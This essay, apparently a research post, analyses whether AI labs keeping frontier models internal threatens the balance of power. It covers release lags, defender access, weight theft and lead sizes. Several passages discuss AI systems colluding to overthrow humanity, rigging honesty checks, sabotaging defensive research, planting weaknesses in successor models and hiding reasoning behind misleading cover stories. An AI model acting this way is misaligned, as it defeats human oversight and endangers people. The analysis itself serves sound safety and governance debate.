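Mills reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their products, so an optimist can argue that each company could counter the other. This is probably the best reply to the fear that one company will take over, but it supports only parity between the two, and everyone else would still lack access to such models. It also assumes that the two companies would oppose each other in a crisis.

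Several participants in the LessWrong discussion doubted that the AI systems themselves would keep one another in check. Lukas Finnveden suggested that several superintelligent systems with goals hostile to people would have reason to cooperate, overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Abram Demski added that even hundreds of leading companies might provide little variety, because they would train their models with similar methods on similar data. A shared flaw could then turn many apparently independent defenders against people at once.

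Another commenter, GideonF, replied that an AI might do better by betraying the others. If three systems would otherwise split the future equally, people could offer one of them 80 percent for its help. Thane Ruthenis answered that people could not enforce such a deal, because the AI could break it once it no longer needed them and might rig any tools it supplied for checking its honesty.

The argument therefore holds only if there are several strong AIs and at least one of them will defend people. This condition applies to released models too, but outside researchers can study those for signs of bad behavior. For hidden models, they have to rely on the developer and a few invited testers.

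### Whether competition will keep forcing releases

Competition forced releases in the past, most clearly after ChatGPT appeared, but a company only has to match its rivals' *products*. If the two leading companies both hold back their best models, neither loses customers to the other. The quality of public AI then depends partly on the companies trailing them, including open-weight developers.

Patel expects the pressure to release models to weaken further as companies use more of their own AI. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes the figures behind this view from a leaked letter by the investment firm Situational Awareness. According to the letter, about a third of the world's Claude use was inside Anthropic, up from less than 10 percent in the first half of 2026. More than 70 percent of the company's computing went to training, experiments or its own use of Claude,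 which would leave less than 30 percent for serving customers.

The letter's figures are an investor's estimates, and Anthropic still needs customers to help pay for its computing. Competition will therefore probably keep companies releasing models. But the access premise requires them to release their *best* models, and competition puts much less pressure on them to do that.

### Serving defenders first

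A release lag helps defenders when the company gives them a dangerous model before anyone else, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Delaney and Acharya had proposed this in 2025. They described the time between a capability first appearing inside a company and its public release as a possible "adaptation buffer", in which security firms could use the new model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar.

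Protection was uneven. Glasswing's partners got Mythos Preview 42 days after Anthropic's staff did. Ordinary customers could not use Anthropic's best public model to search source code for vulnerabilities until Fable 5.1 went on sale on September 1, 189 days after staff first had Mythos Preview. Z.ai had already announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, and that model could build complete attacks by itself. A small software firm outside the program could have faced an attacker with GLM-5.3 more than two weeks before it could check its own code with a Claude model of that class. The firm could also have used GLM-5.3 to check its code, if it knew how and was willing to run a Chinese model.

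Many such firms rely on software that Glasswing's members maintain, so the repairs helped them somewhat. But *Beware delaying public deployment* guesses that giving access to a few partners misses most of the benefits of full release, such as letting society learn what the new AI can do.

A program like this also protects partners mainly against third parties. If the danger came from the company that owns the model, or from the model itself, the defenders would depend on their attacker for protection. Demski made a version of this point about "AI 2027", where the best AI systems all belong to one coalition. Those systems could fail to produce any defensive technology that stood in their way, or produce a poor version of it.

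Davidson thought people might catch an AI doing this. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising ideas for defense and have human experts make their own list. If the experts listed an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the company would have reason to be suspicious. Kokotajlo replied that experts disagree about which ideas are best, so an AI could fund plenty of impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that mattered. Davidson's test would work better with a second, independent AI for comparison, which a defender who can use only one company's strongest model doesn't have.

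### When a private lead leaks

Secrets also escape through departing employees, who can spread an idea fairly quickly, as LaMDA's builders did after leaving Google. But they normally take knowledge, not weights, so their new employer still has to train a model. Such departures help other developers catch up over a year or so but do little for a defender who needs protection next month.

Theft is faster because the thief gets a finished model. Delaney and Acharya point out that a country hoping to overtake the leader would want to steal an internal model as soon as training ended rather than wait for the public version. Anyone who had stolen Mythos Preview on its first day of internal use would have had it six weeks before the defenders in Glasswing. A thief also wouldn't have to run the separate classifiers that block dangerous requests.

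Stealing an unreleased model may restore parity between the company and the thief, but it leaves everyone else facing two holders of a model they can't use. The company loses its advantage and may not know it. Delaney and Acharya worry most about the theft of a model that can automate AI research, because China could combine it with a greater ability to build power plants and data centers.

In 2025, security was well short of what this threat requires. The research organization RAND had defined five levels of protection, the lowest to stop hobbyists and the highest to stop the most capable attackers. Google reported that its precautions for Gemini 2.5 matched the second level. Delaney and Acharya also cite a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and a US government employee who accidentally leaked access to at least 52 xAI models in July 2025. Companies have spent more on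 security since, and Anthropic said in 2026 that protecting against theft had delayed its frontier training by more than a month. Better protection makes theft less likely, but it also keeps a legitimate lead private for longer.

### What attackers were using in autumn 2026

Evidence from actual attacks does not so far suggest that hidden models have upset the balance between attack and defense. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had warned of a marked rise in attacks since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Their methods were not new, and the agency said that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

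Defenders could therefore have stopped most of these attacks without frontier AI. Those who didn't had problems with passwords, updates or staffing that releasing Model 2 would not have solved. This somewhat supports Buterin's view that ordinary defenses have a lot of room to improve.

But attacks by criminals are a poor test of what the owner of a much stronger model could do, because criminals don't have one. The nearest example is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which Mills attributes to unreleased models. Hugging Face had to defend itself against AI it could not buy. The break-in is a real case of a hidden model harming an outsider, though one incident doesn't show that better access would have stopped the intrusion.

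### Keeping the best models internal for good

Anthropic and OpenAI employees who think future models may be too dangerous to release have revived the question of whether the public should ever get them. Mills describes one proposal to keep the most capable AI inside the leading companies and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics.

The main argument for internal use is that nobody can prevent every misuse by the public. Among hundreds of millions of users, a few will keep trying to get around the safeguards until they get help with a biological weapon. *Beware delaying public deployment* generally favors release but accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. It even considers always keeping public models well behind, to give defenders with early access the largest possible advantage. But this would cost a great deal of revenue and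 require years of discipline. If strong models still reached the public suddenly, through theft or a change of policy, society would be less prepared than if they had arrived gradually.

Public release also helps competitors with their own AI research. The same essay calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of release, because it speeds up the whole field and shrinks the leader's lead. People who want a balance of power see the smaller lead as an advantage, so the two sides may agree about the effects of releasing a model and still disagree about whether to release it.

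Patel argues against keeping a model internal permanently because the company would use it to build its successor. If a company can't trust a model with the public, he says, it should trust it even less with this work, since a hostile model could plant hidden weaknesses in the next one. He regards the problems of safe public use as a subset of those a company must solve before automating its research. *Beware delaying public deployment* adds that the AI doing the research will shape the goals of later systems, so a safety check just before those systems go on sale may come too late.

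Patel's subset claim is only partly right. A perfectly obedient model would be fairly safe with a company's own engineers but very dangerous with a terrorist, so it could be safe enough for research but not for release. His argument is much stronger for models that might deceive their supervisors. Mills's sources describe both problems, including internal models that hide their reasoning or write misleading cover stories. Canceling a release doesn't remove the danger of deception.

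Three proposals would link internal use to release or to time. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would apply whether or not the company released the model. Patel would start a 90-day clock only when the public received the model. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would allow companies to use only publicly released models for their research, with no further wait. If Anthropic had released its models on the same dates in 2026, it could have started AI research with a model of Mythos Preview's class on:

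- May 25 under a 90-day version of Amodei's rule, counting from first internal use,
- June 9 under Brinton's rule, when Fable 5 went on sale, and
- September 7 under Patel's.

In practice, Patel's and Brinton's rules would give the company a strong reason to release sooner. That would help support the access premise, which Amodei's rule would not affect, but it would not restore access completely. Patel would accept a public model with safeguards in dangerous fields and uses Fable 5 as his example of an adequate release, so defenders would still have lacked the cybersecurity skills they most needed.

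Patel also hopes that public use would reveal problems before a model takes over research. AdamYedidia, who found the essay persuasive overall, is less convinced that a trouble-free period would prove much. A model that wanted to be trusted with research would have good reason to behave well for 90 days. Public use would better expose accidental faults, which have so far vastly outnumbered deliberate ones.

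A company could instead let outsiders examine its hidden models. Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish their internal models' scores and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. The public would then know which models exist and whether parity holds, and many more people could look for hostile behavior. Terrorists would not get the weights, but most defenders would still be unable to use the models to protect themselves.

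### How large and how lasting a lead must be

Whether a given lead is dangerous depends partly on how AI progresses. Buterin told 80,000 Hours, an organization that publishes interviews on global problems, that if every AI improves exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, the ratio grows in favor of whoever has a small lead. The worst case is a sudden jump, where whoever makes the first breakthrough can use it to find all the other breakthroughs.

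The difference is easy to calculate. If a follower repeats the leader's progress after a fixed delay, and power doubles at a steady rate, then

leader's power / follower's power = 2^(lead / doubling time)

| Doubling time | Ratio with a 3-month lead | Ratio with a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 |

Nobody has a good unit for an AI's power, so the table only shows how the importance of the same lead depends on how fast power grows. A three-month lead is a small advantage if power doubles every year, but an eightfold advantage if it doubles every month.

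Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about how long a lead is dangerous. Kokotajlo thinks six months is probably too long during a period of very rapid self-improvement, because the stronger AI could think of a plan the defenders had missed or sabotage their preparations. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. Even then, at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expects the extra work of making one to set a company back by more than three months. Davidson thinks six months is fine, since an AI would need years to build the factories and machines for a physical takeover, and its rivals could use that time.

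Measured gaps are near the lower of these limits. Brinton compared the Claude models available to Anthropic's staff with those on sale each day from late February to late September 2026, and found an average difference of about 5 points on AECI, or 5.4 if the time when Anthropic had withdrawn Fable is included. By the conversions Mowshowitz and dprkay used for AECI, 5 points is roughly two to three months of progress. Customers could also buy OpenAI's models, so the gap between Anthropic's staff and the public as a whole was probably smaller. Kokotajlo's limits are for one developer's lead over another, which may be smaller still when both have hidden models. But his limits also apply to a period of much faster progress, when a lead of two or three months would mean a far larger difference in capability.

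A lead also has to last long enough for its owner to do something that others can't undo. Hacking takes the least time. In the six weeks before Anthropic's partners could begin repairs with Mythos Preview, an owner with worse intentions could have done serious damage. Replacing an army with robots would take years, so a lead of a few months would not be enough by itself.

Political and commercial power lies somewhere in between. Kokotajlo suggests that hostile AI could use a short lead to arrange a merger of its rivals or drive them out of business with better products, leaving nobody to catch up. The years of construction that Davidson describes would then give little protection, because the second-strongest AI would belong to the same owner. Rivals that survived would still need to know they were behind, and a company that first learns of a six-month lead when the other side starts building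 has already lost six months it could have used to prepare.
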